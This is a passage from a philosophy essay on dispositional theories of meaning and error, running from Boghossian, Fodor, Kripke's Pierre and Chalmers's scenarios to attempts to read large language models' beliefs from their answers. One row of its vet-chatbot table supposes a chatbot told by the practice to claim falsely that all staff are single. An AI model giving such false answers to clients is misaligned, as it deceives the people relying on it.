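One candidate for M was agreement with the community, which the British philosopher Crispin Wright proposed in 1980. Boghossian replied that if a horse-like cow on a dark night can fool him, it can fool 17,000 people like him. Karl's whole village would take the fox for a dog, so by this standard his answer is correct. Place, in *Two Theories of Meaning*, appeals to a community's practice of correcting errors. This is better, because a neighbour standing nearer to the fox would correct Karl. But a neighbour can also correct him wrongly, so the theorist must say which corrections count.

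The other candidate was a set of conditions O in which people can't go wrong. It would have to make the following true for every person S and every concept R:

O → (S judges that x is R → x is R)

Boghossian had one argument for properties such as shape, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. If a thing's shape is independent of our judgements, we shouldn't expect any conditions to guarantee that our judgements about it are true. Pain is different, since it is at least plausible that people can't be wrong about their own pains. He knew that this would not persuade someone who doubts that any property is so independent, so he gave a second argument that applies to all concepts:

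1. What a person believes when he sees something depends on what else he believes.
2. Given suitable other beliefs, almost any sight can produce almost any belief. A man called Neil may see a currawong, a different bird, and think that it is a magpie. Perhaps he believes that magpies look like that, or that only magpies live nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie.
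3. The conditions O must therefore exclude every set of beliefs that could lead Neil from some other thing to the thought of a magpie. There seems to be no end to these sets.
4. Since the theorist can't list them one by one, he needs a general description of them that uses no intentional terms.
5. To give one, he would need to say in such terms what it is to have a belief with a certain content. The dispositional theory was meant to tell us that.

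Good light and a short distance don't prevent mistakes that come from false beliefs. If Karl is at a dog show and believes that every animal on a lead there is a dog, he may call a fox on a lead "Hund" even at noon from a metre away.

Boghossian concluded that no dispositional account can explain meaning in non-intentional terms. His argument is broader than Chisholm's, which showed only that one definition had to mention belief. But it assumes that the theorist must deal with the other beliefs before defining this one. Lewis's method defines all of them together, so such a theory could mention Neil's other beliefs without circularity. Boghossian could reply that the psychological theory would then provide the explanation, and the ideal conditions would no longer be needed. That seems right, but it doesn't refute Lewis's approach.

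### Warren's defence

Another way out is to stop asking for conditions in which mistakes are impossible. Jared Warren took it in "Killing Kripkenstein's Monster" (2020), probably the most developed recent defence of dispositionalism. As Berg sets it out, a man means addition by "+" if he is disposed to answer with the sum, and the disposition meets these requirements:

- The situations are *normal*, meaning that nothing inside or outside him is interfering with his general thinking.
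- The disposition is *general*, meaning that he gives this answer in the overwhelming majority of situations in the relevant class.
- The answer is *stable*, meaning that the proportion of other answers approaches zero as he makes more and more independent attempts.

Warren defined interference in terms of the circumstances in which a person's mental abilities evolved and developed. Oxygen affects how we think, but it doesn't count as interference, because our ancestors always had it.

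This account works well for an occasional failure to carry a digit in addition. If a man has a general and stable disposition to carry the 1 in normal situations but forgets it in the seventeenth step of a long sum, the slip is a mistake in adding. The account also fits how we treat other dispositions. Sugar is soluble even if it fails to dissolve in water already saturated with sugar, and a man can be disposed to add even when a headache stops him.

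Warren's account works less well for animals, such as the fox, than for arithmetic. Human eyes evolved in a world where it got dark every evening, so dusk isn't obviously an interference. If dusk is normal, stability doesn't exclude Karl's mistake, because he will tend to say "Hund" however often he looks at foxes in that light. Generality may still give the right answer, since he recognises most foxes by day, but the result then depends on how one counts the situations, which was also the problem with the majority repair.

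Berg raises a different problem for the stability requirement. Suppose a man works out 68 + 57 repeatedly, always answering 125, and his attempts are numbered. *Temporal quaddition* is the function that gives 5 on every prime-numbered attempt and the ordinary sum on the rest. His answers differ from temporal quaddition only on the prime-numbered attempts. There are 168 primes among the first 1,000 numbers and 78,498 among the first million, so the proportion of answers that differ falls from about 17 per cent to about 8, and continues to fall towards zero. By Warren's standard, his answers are therefore stable for temporal quaddition as well as for addition.

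Warren can't single out addition by choosing the function that best fits a person's answers, because people make slips, and some contrived function fits all the answers, slips included, better than addition does. If he tolerates exceptions, he can't exclude temporal quaddition, and if he doesn't, he can't exclude the sum with forgotten carries. He seems to need some further reason to prefer addition, perhaps that it is simpler or more natural.

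Warren admitted that some mistakes may happen even in normal situations. Berg considers this fatal to Warren's account, because if dispositions in normal situations fix what a speaker means, there is no standard by which the speaker's answer in such a situation could be a mistake. Warren can reply that a general disposition allows exceptions, and that an exception is a mistake by the standard the other answers set. Berg's stronger case is a man who calls both elms and beeches "elm" in good conditions, although he knows that they are different trees and that the word covers only one of them. His disposition to use "elm" for both is normal, general and stable, so on Warren's account the word means "elm or beech" for him. But he would say that he can't tell them apart. To avoid this result, a theorist probably has to count the man's readiness to defer to people who can, and Berg objects that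 the standard then lies outside the speaker.

### The learning period and biological function

The American philosopher Fred Dretske had suggested in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that a word gets its meaning while a person is learning it. While Karl was learning "Hund", his teachers showed him dogs and corrected him if he used the word for anything else. By the end of his lessons, the word had become a sign of dogs. On this account it keeps that meaning afterwards, so Karl's yes at dusk is a mistake because a fox caused it.

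It isn't clear when the lessons end, since people go on correcting one another all their lives. A bigger difficulty is that if someone had shown Karl a fox at dusk during his lessons, he would have said "Hund" then too. His dispositions as a pupil therefore fit "a dog seen close up or a fox seen at dusk" just as well as his present ones do. Dretske can reply that no one did show Karl such a fox, but this makes the meaning depend on which animals happened to turn up. A child who had only ever met dachshunds would have to mean dachshund by "Hund". And if Karl's teacher had once mistaken a fox for a dog and praised him for calling it "Hund", the word would cover foxes permanently.

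Dretske also appealed to functions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces how he refined the idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Other philosophers drew on evolution. In one version, a person's thoughts are true when the mechanisms that produce them work as evolution shaped them to. This doesn't exclude mistakes, because natural selection can favour a mechanism that is often wrong even when it works properly. A hen that runs from every large bird will run from many harmless geese, but she may live longer than a hen that waits until she is sure the bird is a hawk.

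Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, avoided this in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) by asking when a signal has *helped*. Hens have saved their lives by running from hawks but never by running from geese, so the alarm means hawk even if most alarms are false. Similarly, "Hund" survives in German because speakers have used it to tell one another useful things when dogs were about, so applying it to a fox is a mistake. Boghossian declined to say whether her theory was of the kind he was attacking. The theory has trouble with finer distinctions, though. If all the birds that ever attacked hens were hawks, they were also all predators. The alarm then helped hens escape from hawks and from predators on exactly the same occasions, so we can't tell from its history which of the two it means.

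### Asymmetric dependence

The difficulty is usually called "the disjunction problem", a name the American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it in a 1984 paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a word or a mental symbol means whatever causes it, and both dogs and foxes cause Karl's "Hund", then it should mean "dog or fox". If a blow to the head also makes him think "Hund", it should mean "dog or fox or blow to the head". Researchers meet the same problem when they try to say what a probe has found inside a language model.

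In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor looked for the answer in a relation between the causes. On a dark night a cow may make someone think "horse", but only because horses make him think "horse". If horses did not have this effect on him, cows wouldn't either. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone who learned never to confuse cows with horses would still think "horse" when he saw a horse. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. Applied to Karl, "Hund" means dog if:

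1. it is a law that dogs cause "Hund";
2. some things that are not dogs also cause "Hund";
3. for every such kind of thing Y, if dogs did not cause "Hund", Ys would not cause it either, but if Ys did not cause "Hund", dogs still would.

The second clause concerns what Fodor called robustness, the fact that a word keeps its meaning even when something other than what it means causes someone to use it. *Fodor*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, points out that a simple causal theory can't explain this.

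The condition gives the right result for the fox. If Karl's teachers had taught him to use "Hund" for chairs, neither dogs nor foxes would make him say it. If he learned to recognise foxes by their gait, he would stop calling them "Hund" at dusk but still use the word for dogs. The rival meaning "dog or fox" fails because his use of "Hund" for foxes depends on his use of it for dogs, but not the reverse. Since the three clauses contain no intentional terms, Fodor does not have to appeal to ideal conditions or a period of lessons.

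The result changes if we imagine the link with dogs broken in another way. If breeders had made all dogs look like sheep, Karl would no longer recognise them, but he would still say "Hund" to foxes at dusk, which would look the way dogs used to look. The link with foxes would remain after the link with dogs was lost. Both links depend on the dog-like pattern of light, so the condition now seems to imply that "Hund" means "thing that looks like a dog". That is close to Quine's stimulus meaning, on which Karl makes no mistake about the fox.

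Fodor's defenders can answer that Karl recognises dogs in many ways. If dogs' looks changed, he would go by their bark or ask their owners, so no single pattern is necessary for his use of the word. This is a fair answer for an adult, but a small child may have only one way of recognising a dog.

The blow to the head is a harder case for Fodor than the fox. If it sets off the right nerve cells, it might make Karl say "Hund" even if his teachers had taught him to use the word for chairs. The blow would then cause "Hund" whether or not dogs did, and the third clause would be false. Fodor could exclude such causes by considering only cases in which Karl applies the word to something, but he would then have to explain "applies". Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, argue that Fodor failed to give conditions that are both naturalistic and sufficient for meaning.

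Many readers will also suspect that Fodor has the order of explanation backwards. Foxes at dusk make Karl say "Hund" because he takes them for dogs and "Hund" means dog. The dependence of his saying "Hund" to foxes on his saying it to dogs then seems to result from what he means and believes, in which case it can't be what his meaning consists in. Fodor can reply that the dependence may have another explanation, perhaps in how Karl's brain is wired, but nobody has found that wiring. When we judge that Karl would stop saying "Hund" to foxes if he stopped saying it to dogs, we seem to rely on already knowing what he means by the word.

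Boghossian thought that asymmetric dependence faced the same difficulties as ideal conditions. The third clause shows why. To test it for foxes, we have to imagine that foxes never make Karl say "Hund", and a fox might do so through any of the endless background beliefs in Boghossian's argument, such as the belief that every animal at a dog show is a dog. But Fodor doesn't have to list these beliefs. He claims only that dogs would still make Karl say "Hund" if foxes never did, and this can be true even if nobody can describe in physical terms all the ways a fox might mislead Karl.

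## Mistakes about which individual or substance it is

Karl's mistake about the fox at dusk is about what kind of animal it is. People also make mistakes about which individual they are dealing with. Chisholm's Jones knew what an aunt is but failed to recognise his own aunt at the station. Karl's mistake counts against defining a word's meaning by what a speaker is willing to apply it to, while mistakes about individuals count against defining belief by the sentences a person is willing to accept, as Carnap did in 1947.

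### Ralph and the man in the brown hat

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, imagined a man called Ralph who thinks a man in a brown hat is a spy, having glimpsed him several times in suspicious circumstances. Ralph also knows vaguely of a grey-haired pillar of the community called Bernard J. Ortcutt, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. The man in the brown hat is Ortcutt. Ralph says yes if someone asks him whether the man in the brown hat is a spy, but sincerely says no if asked whether Ortcutt is one.

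If we say that Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy, we have to accept that he believes this while sincerely denying "Ortcutt is a spy". We could instead say that he only believes that *the man in the brown hat* is a spy, and that we can't replace this description with another. But Quine objected that this no longer relates Ralph to any man, although there plainly is someone he suspects.

Quine distinguished two senses of "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". With "∃x" for "there is an x such that", they are:

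- notional: Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy);
- relational: ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy).

In the notional sense, Ralph merely believes that there are spies, as most people do, while in the relational sense there is a particular person whom he believes to be a spy. Similarly, someone who wants a sloop may want a particular boat or only "relief from slooplessness".

Quine thought the relational formula made no sense as it stands, because whether Ortcutt satisfies it seems to depend on how one describes him. He replaced it with a relation between a believer, a property and an object, as in "Ralph believes being a spy of Ortcutt". This stays true whatever one calls Ortcutt. Ralph also believes *not* being a spy of Ortcutt, because he thinks the man at the beach is not a spy. Quine denied that this makes Ralph inconsistent, since Ralph does not attribute to anyone the single property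 of being both a spy and not a spy.

Salmon (1995), in *Relational Belief*, argues that the original formula made sense all along. In 1990, when he presented the paper, "In 1978, x was a Republican" was true with "George Bush" for x and false with "the United States President", although both referred to the same man. Yet it still made sense to ask whether Bush himself was a Republican in 1978. Salmon's argument seems right, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to infer Ralph's beliefs from his answers. Both Quine and Salmon allow that the relational report can be true, and Ralph's answer to a question about "Ortcutt" is misleading about whether it is.

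*The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions* (McKinsey 1999) gives a more everyday example. McKinsey's friend Larry, a philosopher with an untrimmed beard and rumpled clothes, is queuing at a conference hotel when the desk clerk shouts to a guard to throw him out. McKinsey can truly say "The desk clerk believes that Larry is a street person". The clerk would not assent to "Larry is a street person", because he doesn't know that the man is called Larry. He would assent to "That man is a street person", but on another occasion those words would be about someone else, so they don't have the same intension as the sentence about Larry. Carnap's 1947 analysis requires assent to a sentence with the same intension, so it seems to imply that the clerk lacks a belief he obviously has.

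### Pierre and his two cities

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, found a harder case by setting out the principles people ordinarily use to get from what someone says to what he believes:

- *Disquotation*: if a normal speaker of English sincerely assents to "p" after reflection, he believes that p. Other languages have their own versions of the principle.
- *Strengthened disquotation*: a normal speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to "p" in this way if and only if he believes that p.
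- *Translation*: if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into any other language is true in that language.

None of these is a behavioural definition of belief. "Sincerely" excludes liars and actors, and a "normal" speaker has to mean by the sentence what other speakers mean by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explicitly makes a similar requirement, that the person accept the sentence "competently". A behaviourist would still have to explain these qualifications, but Kripke's puzzle arises even if he can.

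Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He has heard about a famous city called "Londres" and says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without lessons or a dictionary. He learns that they call the city "London", and he assents to "London is not pretty". He never realises that London is Londres, and he continues to say "Londres est jolie" in French. The argument then runs as follows:

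1. Pierre is a normal French speaker and sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie" after reflection.
2. By the French version of disquotation, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true in French.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre is also a normal English speaker who is not reticent, and he is not disposed to assent to "London is pretty".
5. By strengthened disquotation, Pierre does not believe that London is pretty.
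6. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other.

We can avoid the contradiction by giving up the strengthened principle. But Pierre assents to "London is not pretty", so by simple disquotation he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Kripke objected that Pierre may be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. However carefully he reasons, he can't discover that one of his beliefs is false, because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. He also can't reason normally from what he supposedly believes. Suppose he had said in France that if New York is pretty, so is "Londres". Together with "London is not pretty", this implies that New York is not pretty. But Pierre would commit a fallacy if he drew that conclusion while thinking the two names might belong to different cities.

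Ignoring one of his languages doesn't help either. If we ignore his French, we have to say that he stopped believing London was pretty when he moved, although he insists that he hasn't changed his mind. If we ignore his English, we can't say that he now believes London is not pretty. But if an electric shock wiped out all his memories of France and French, he would be just like his neighbours, who do believe this. Losing memories couldn't give him a new belief, so he must already have it.

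Carnap's 1947 definition avoids the outright contradiction because it requires only that Pierre accept *some* sentence with the right meaning. He accepts "Londres est jolie", so he believes that London is pretty, even though he refuses to accept the English sentence. But the definition also implies that he believes that London is not pretty.

*On Beliefs* (Bjørdal 1996) also treats belief as a disposition to assent. It accepts such results and argues for them with another of Kripke's examples. A man hears Paderewski play the piano and agrees with a friend at the concert that Paderewski is an accomplished musician. Later he hears about a statesman called Paderewski, does not realise that this is the pianist, and agrees with a second friend that Paderewski is not an accomplished musician. The first friend surely believes that Paderewski is an accomplished musician, and the second believes that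 he isn't. If the man really agreed with both of them, he believes both things.

This is a good argument, but it makes the behavioural definition less useful. The man now says yes and no to the same English sentence. Bjørdal adopts Salmon's analysis, on which a person believes a proposition only relative to some way of grasping it, so the man can accept the same proposition in one way and reject it in another. Bjørdal notes that these ways of grasping can't simply be sentences, because here there is only one sentence. To predict the man's answer, an observer has to know which Paderewski he takes the question to be about, and "takes" is an intentional term.

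Other philosophers deny that Pierre has the contradictory beliefs. According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, David Lewis held that both reports about Pierre are true, although Pierre believes neither the proposition expressed by "London is pretty" nor the one expressed by "London is not pretty". *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that Pierre's assents don't justify attributing either belief to him. Kripke himself offered no solution. These philosophers disagree about what Pierre believes even though they agree about every sentence he would accept or reject in either language.

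### Twin Earth

Pierre could discover his mistake by looking at a map, but in 1975 Hilary Putnam described a mistake that a speaker could not discover by looking at anything. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet just like ours, except that its lakes and rivers contain a different compound, called XYZ, instead of H₂O. Without chemistry, nobody could tell the two liquids apart. Suppose a sailor from England in 1750 finds himself on Twin Earth. Someone hands him a glass of XYZ and asks "Water?", and he says yes.

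If "water" in the sailor's English applies only to the substance in the lakes at home, he is as wrong about what is in the glass as Karl was about the fox. But Karl could have discovered his mistake by walking closer, and a neighbour with better eyesight could have corrected him. The sailor is already holding the glass in daylight, and everyone he knows would agree with him.

Carnap's 1955 definition implies that the sailor is right. Carnap required that the condition for applying a word be an observable property, and XYZ has every property of water that the sailor could observe. Carnap might have accepted this result and said that chemists later gave "water" a stricter meaning than it had for the sailor.

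Kripke argued that "water" picked out H₂O even for people who didn't know water's composition. If Kripke is right, Chalmers points out in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, Carnap's method gets the intension of "water" wrong, because those people were not disposed to single out H₂O in the cases a linguist might describe to them.

### Describing the whole case

Carnap's unicorn questions, like the cards he imagined feeding to his robot, suggest a way to deal with all these mistakes, because they describe things to the speaker, who doesn't have to recognise anything. Chalmers defends Carnap by making the descriptions complete. A *scenario* is a whole way the world might be, marked to show who the speaker is and when she is speaking, so that words like "I" and "now" refer to something. A word's *primary intension* for a speaker assigns to each scenario the things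 she would judge the word to apply to if she reasoned ideally and supposed that the scenario was actual.

Chalmers added ideal reasoning because describing a case does not prevent every mistake. Suppose a woman miscalculates and thinks 36 + 27 = 73. She might give this answer whatever scenario the linguist describes. By Carnap's test, "36 + 27 = 73" would then be analytic for her, although it is false. If she reasoned ideally, she would answer 63.

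He asked the speaker to suppose that the scenario is actual because of "water". If an English speaker supposes that the lakes around her actually contain XYZ and always have, she will conclude that water is XYZ. If she asks instead what would have been true if XYZ had filled the lakes, she may say that they would have contained something other than water. Chalmers calls the intension for this second kind of question *secondary*. For a speaker on Earth, where the lakes contain H₂O, the two intensions give these results:

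| What the lakes contain in the scenario | "Water" picks out, if the scenario is actual | "Water" picks out, if the scenario merely might have been |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H₂O | H₂O | H₂O |
| XYZ | XYZ | H₂O |

Carnap's questions can therefore reveal the primary intension of "water" to someone who knows no chemistry, even if Kripke is right about its secondary intension.

The method gives the right result for the fox. A full description of Karl's walk includes the animal's ancestry and how it would look at noon, and may also mention a man with poor eyesight who points at it and says "Hund". Given this description, Karl would not apply "Hund" to the animal, so by his own considered judgement he made a mistake at dusk. The method also avoids the problem with looking closer, because Karl would learn from a complete description that the zoo sign was wrong.

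For the sailor, the scenario includes the chemistry of both planets. If the liquid in the glass is a different compound from the liquid at home, he would probably say that it isn't water, in which case his yes was a mistake. If he would still call it water, his word covers both liquids. The linguist has to let him consider facts that nobody in 1750 could observe, so Chalmers's account does not keep Carnap's restriction to observable properties.

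For Pierre, the description would make clear that he heard about the same city in France and in England. He would then apply both names to it and give up either "Londres est jolie" or "London is not pretty". In other scenarios, however, the pretty city he heard about in France is not the one he moved to, and both sentences he accepts are true. The two names therefore have different primary intensions for him, and we can explain why a good logician accepts both sentences.

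Kripke would probably have said that this still doesn't answer his question. He allowed that one can describe everything about Pierre in other terms, for example by saying that Pierre thinks the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not, but he wanted to know whether Pierre believes that *London* is pretty. To answer that with primary intensions, we have to say how similar Pierre's intension for "Londres" must be to ours for "London" before we may translate one word as the other. Pierre's friends in France have heard different things about London, and we translate "Londres" as "London" for all of them.

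### The words of the description

A description that contained the word "dog" would be a poor test of what Karl means by "Hund", because his answer might show only that he knows the translation. Chalmers therefore needs a basic vocabulary that can settle where every other word applies without containing those words. He says that the existence of such a vocabulary is a substantive claim, and refers to arguments for it elsewhere. For "Hund", the description could start with anatomy and ancestry. But the method can't test the basic words themselves, so Chalmers concedes that it is incomplete.

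Names are harder to avoid than "dog". Kripke pointed out that Pierre might have learned the same description for both "London" and "Londres", such as "the largest city in England, where Buckingham Palace is". He still needn't conclude that they name one city, because he may also think that "England" and "Angleterre" name different countries, each with its own palace. One could replace "England" with a description too, but Kripke knew of no convincing reason to think that repeating this would eventually produce descriptions that pick out a single city without using names or words for natural kinds.

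A defender of Chalmers can reply that the description of the scenario may mention a name without using it. It could trace the sound "Londres" from Pierre back through a series of speakers to a certain city, and trace the sound "London" back to the same city. This identifies the city without naming it, and it fits Kripke's own view that a name gets its reference through a chain of speakers. But on Kripke's view, a learner joins the chain by intending to use the name for whatever the others use it for. If a farmer hears about London and calls his dog "London", the sound he uses also traces back to the city, but he uses it to refer to the dog. To distinguish the farmer from Pierre, the description would have to mention what each of them intends.

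People can also misunderstand descriptions. Kripke noted that Pierre might learn "lapin" from animals in France and "rabbit" from animals in England, and suppose that they are two species that look alike. If a linguist tests "lapin" by describing, in English, an animal whose parents were both rabbits, Pierre will say that it is not a "lapin". Like Karl with the fox, he answers wrongly because he takes the animal to be of a kind it isn't. The linguist can avoid this by describing the animal's teeth and feet, provided that Pierre doesn't misunderstand those words too. So the test works only if the speaker understands the description, and the theorist has to say what that understanding consists in.

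### Ideal reasoning

Nobody could read a description of a whole world, so no one will ever give most of the answers that fix a word's primary intension. Chalmers acknowledges that this is a large idealisation. He also grants that his account no longer defines meaning by a procedure anyone could carry out, and that it reduces meaning to something natural only if someone has already reduced ideal reasoning to something natural.

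Probably no one could do this without mentioning what the speaker means. Kripke's point about ideal conditions also applies, since the answer 73 is a mistake only if the woman means addition by "+". Chalmers considers the suggestion that a speaker ought to give certain answers about "Pferd" *because* of what she means by it, but he takes no position on whether meaning or ideal reasoning comes first. He thinks that we have some grasp of what people ought to conclude in a given case, and that we can use it to explain meaning either way.

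Boghossian's example of Neil raises a related problem. Neil takes a currawong for a magpie because the Pope has called it one. From a full description, he would learn about the bird's anatomy and ancestry, and what the Pope said. He could then conclude that the Pope was wrong, or that "magpie" applies to more birds than he had thought. Which conclusion is reasonable seems to depend on whether he uses "magpie" for a certain kind of bird or for whatever the Pope calls a magpie, but we were supposed to learn that from the primary intension.

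Rupert (2016) argues in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori* that bodily contact with the world, and the unconscious processing that comes with it, can change how people are disposed to apply their concepts in ways they could not have reached by reasoning from a complete description. For example, Karl might spend ten years working with dogs and then classify some animals differently. If Rupert is right, the judgments Karl would have made from a description before those ten years might differ from the ones he makes afterwards, even if he never reasoned badly. Chalmers would have to say that the meaning of Karl's word had changed, which is possible but not obviously the right description of someone who has learned more about dogs.

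Chalmers also has a version that uses probabilities. Let D be a full description of a scenario and S a sentence. A speaker's conditional credence in S given D, written cr(S | D), is how confident she is of S supposing that D is true. Let cr* be the credence she would have if she reasoned ideally. Then S is true in the scenario if cr*(S | D) is high, and false if it is low. This lets Chalmers avoid the notion of a priori truth (truth that can be known without evidence from experience), which Quine would not have granted him. But credence is a degree of belief, so this definition of meaning explicitly mentions belief. Like Chisholm's repair, it can help answer Quine but not Brentano.

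## Reading a language model's beliefs from its answers

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous collection of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots use such models to answer questions, so anyone can now question a machine much as Carnap's linguist questioned Karl. The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it and apply this rule:

A model believes that p if and only if it answers yes when someone asks it whether p.

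The rule assumes that the model's words mean what ours do. Suppose we show a model a photograph of a fox at dusk and ask "Is this animal a dog?", and it answers yes. As with Karl, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model has mistaken the fox for a dog, or uses "dog" for foxes as well and has made no mistake. We can't choose between these explanations by appealing to the model's beliefs, since we are using the rule to find out what those beliefs are.

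### The vet called Isaac Newton

The rule can also fail when nobody doubts what the words mean. Suppose a veterinary practice has a chatbot on its website and employs a married vet called Isaac Newton. A client asks, "Has Isaac Newton ever been married?" The chatbot answers no, which is true of the physicist Isaac Newton. If we treat a no as a sign that the model believes the opposite, the rule implies that it believes the vet has never been married. But the answer reflects a true belief about the physicist, and the model may have no belief about the vet's marriage.

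The same wrong answer could have come about in other ways, and a further question would often help to tell them apart:

| Why the model answered no | Further question | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It uses "married" only for legal marriages, and the vet had a religious wedding that the law does not recognise | "Did the vet have a religious wedding?" | yes |
| It took the client to be asking about the physicist | "Which Isaac Newton do you mean?" | the physicist |
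| It has a false belief, because the practice's staff file is out of date | "Does the vet have a wife?" | no |
| The practice told it to say that all the staff are single | the first question again, about the vet, without that instruction | yes |

The rule finds the right belief only in the case of the outdated file. We could amend it to require the model to understand the question as the client does and answer sincerely. These conditions bring back intentional terms, as do those in Kripke's principle of disquotation. The amended rule may still help the client, who only wants to know what the chatbot believes and already knows what understanding and sincerity are.

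Further questions don't remove the difficulty, because the model can misunderstand those too. An investigator has to look for the interpretation that makes the best sense of all the answers together, as Davidson's principle of charity requires.

### A language model as Carnap's robot

Carnap imagined a robot that answers questions about descriptions of things, and a language model can now do this. Allen proposed using one to compute intensions, which he treats as functions from possible worlds to extensions. An investigator gives the model a definition and a description of a thing, then asks it whether the thing fits the definition.

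Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, had already built a simpler version. Let c be a concept and e a thing. The model first receives a definition of c and a description of e, and writes an argument about whether e is a c. It then receives its own argument together with the definition and the description, and answers "positive" or "negative". To turn this into a function of the kind he wanted, Allen suggested adding a description of a possible world w:

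e is in the intension of c at w if and only if classify(c, e, w) = positive.

This resembles Chalmers's primary intension, but it uses the model's actual answer instead of the judgement an ideal reasoner would make. Allen's experiments left out w.

He ran them on GPT-4 in October 2023, with three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman". He tested each definition on 100 entries from Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained database, and gave the model a Wikipedia summary of each entry. According to Wikidata, half of the entries fell under the concept and half did not. Of the 600 answers, 18 differed from Wikidata's classification. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was between 0.92 and 0.96 for every definition.

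Allen went through the 18 disagreements and thought that Wikidata was wrong in 12 of them. For example, Wikidata listed an object 29.8 light-years away as a planet, but the model rejected it because the summary described it as a brown dwarf. If Allen is right, most of the model's apparent mistakes were errors in Wikidata. But he was the only reviewer, and some entries caused several of the disagreements (the brown dwarf caused three).

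Carnap's investigator gave the robot a predicate without a definition, because the aim was to discover what the predicate meant for the robot. Allen instead gave the model a definition, told it in the prompt to use only that definition, and tested whether it could apply it.

The model does not seem to have followed the definition it was given. That definition, which the International Astronomical Union adopted on 24 August 2006, says that a planet orbits the Sun. The Sun has only eight planets, so most of the 50 in the sample presumably orbited other stars and do not meet the definition, read literally. Yet the model rejected only the brown dwarf, noting that the summary did not say it orbited the Sun. The model probably relied on the ordinary use of "planet" or took "the Sun" to include other stars. Either way, its good score is better evidence of how it uses the word than of its ability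 to follow a definition, which makes the experiment more like Carnap's after all.

Carnap also allowed his robot to abstain, whereas Allen's prompt told the model to answer "negative" if it lacked the information to be sure. One of Allen's definitions of "woman" came from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who defines women partly by their subordinate position in society. With this definition, the model answered "negative" for Waltraud Klasnic, a former governor of the Austrian state of Styria, and the rationale it gave was that the summary didn't include enough information to decide. By the simple rule, we would have to conclude that the model did not believe she was a woman in Haslanger's sense, and perhaps even that it believed she wasn't one. A robot that could abstain would have shown that it had no view. Allen mentions the option of adding a third answer, "undefined".

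### Sorting wrong answers by their cause

A later study, *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (Allen and Groth, 2024), shows how often a model's disagreement with a database comes from something other than a false belief. It applied the same method to 39 classes from two databases, and a version of GPT-4 disagreed with the databases 213 times. One of the two researchers judged the cause of each disagreement. He attributed 87 to the database, 64 to the model's reasoning, and 62 to descriptions that left out something the model needed. Some of the Wikidata descriptions consisted only of the thing's name. The cases with inadequate descriptions are the closest in the study to the fox at dusk because the model had too little information, although a person who saw only a name would know that he was guessing.

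In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) looked for wrong answers that come from a different use of a word. They took 250 statements that Wikidata counts as true and asked nine models whether each was true according to a Wikipedia summary, and why. GPT-4o then judged from the reasons whether the model disagreed about the facts or about the meaning of a term. The models rejected the statement in 554 of 2,250 cases, or about 25 per cent. GPT-4o attributed 219 of these rejections, about two in five, to a disagreement about meaning. The rate of such disagreements ranged from 4 per cent of all statements for GPT-4o itself to 26 per cent for a small Mistral model.

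One model rejected the statement that chocolate is made from sugar, because the summary described sugar as an ingredient of sweet chocolate but not as a main ingredient. This seems a real difference over what "made from" means. The model also denied that Mary II followed James II as monarch, on the ground that she had "replaced" him, but that could equally be bad reasoning about English history. Allen and Groth acknowledge that their method may confuse differences in meaning with bad reasoning, and that no human checked GPT-4o's judgements. The study also dates from July 2024, and current models might do better. The share of two in five is therefore uncertain, but it suggests that an investigator who counts every wrong answer as a false belief will make many mistakes.

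All these experiments used descriptions in words, which correspond to input B of Carnap's robot. A model that accepts images also has something like input A, the organ of sight, so an investigator can compare its answers to the two. Suppose the model calls a fox in a photograph a dog, but answers no when she describes a fox in words and asks whether it is a dog. As with Karl, it is reasonable to trust the answer to the description and conclude that the model misidentified the animal in the photograph, but this already involves judging which answers are mistakes.

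### Whether a model's words refer to anything

An answer can be wrong only if its words mean something. Some philosophers and linguists doubt that a model's words do. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning connects words with something outside language, especially with what a speaker intends to communicate. On this view, a model trained only on text lacks that connection, so the chatbot's "no" is not a false statement about the vet, and there is no point in asking what mistake led to it.

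One reply is that much of a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports, Piantadosi and Hill defended this view in 2022 by pointing to words such as "justice" and "prime number", which nobody learns by perceiving the things they apply to. "Einhorn" seems to be another such word. The reply is weaker for "Hund", because a model could learn all the connections between "dog", "bark" and "animal" without anything connecting these words to dogs.

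Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look for this connection in the history of the words. They imagine a student, Luke, who knows nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano except a false sentence he has read, that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. It was Kurt Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing. The difference, according to Mandelkern and Linzen, is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model's training text has the same history, so the model's words may refer to Peano too.

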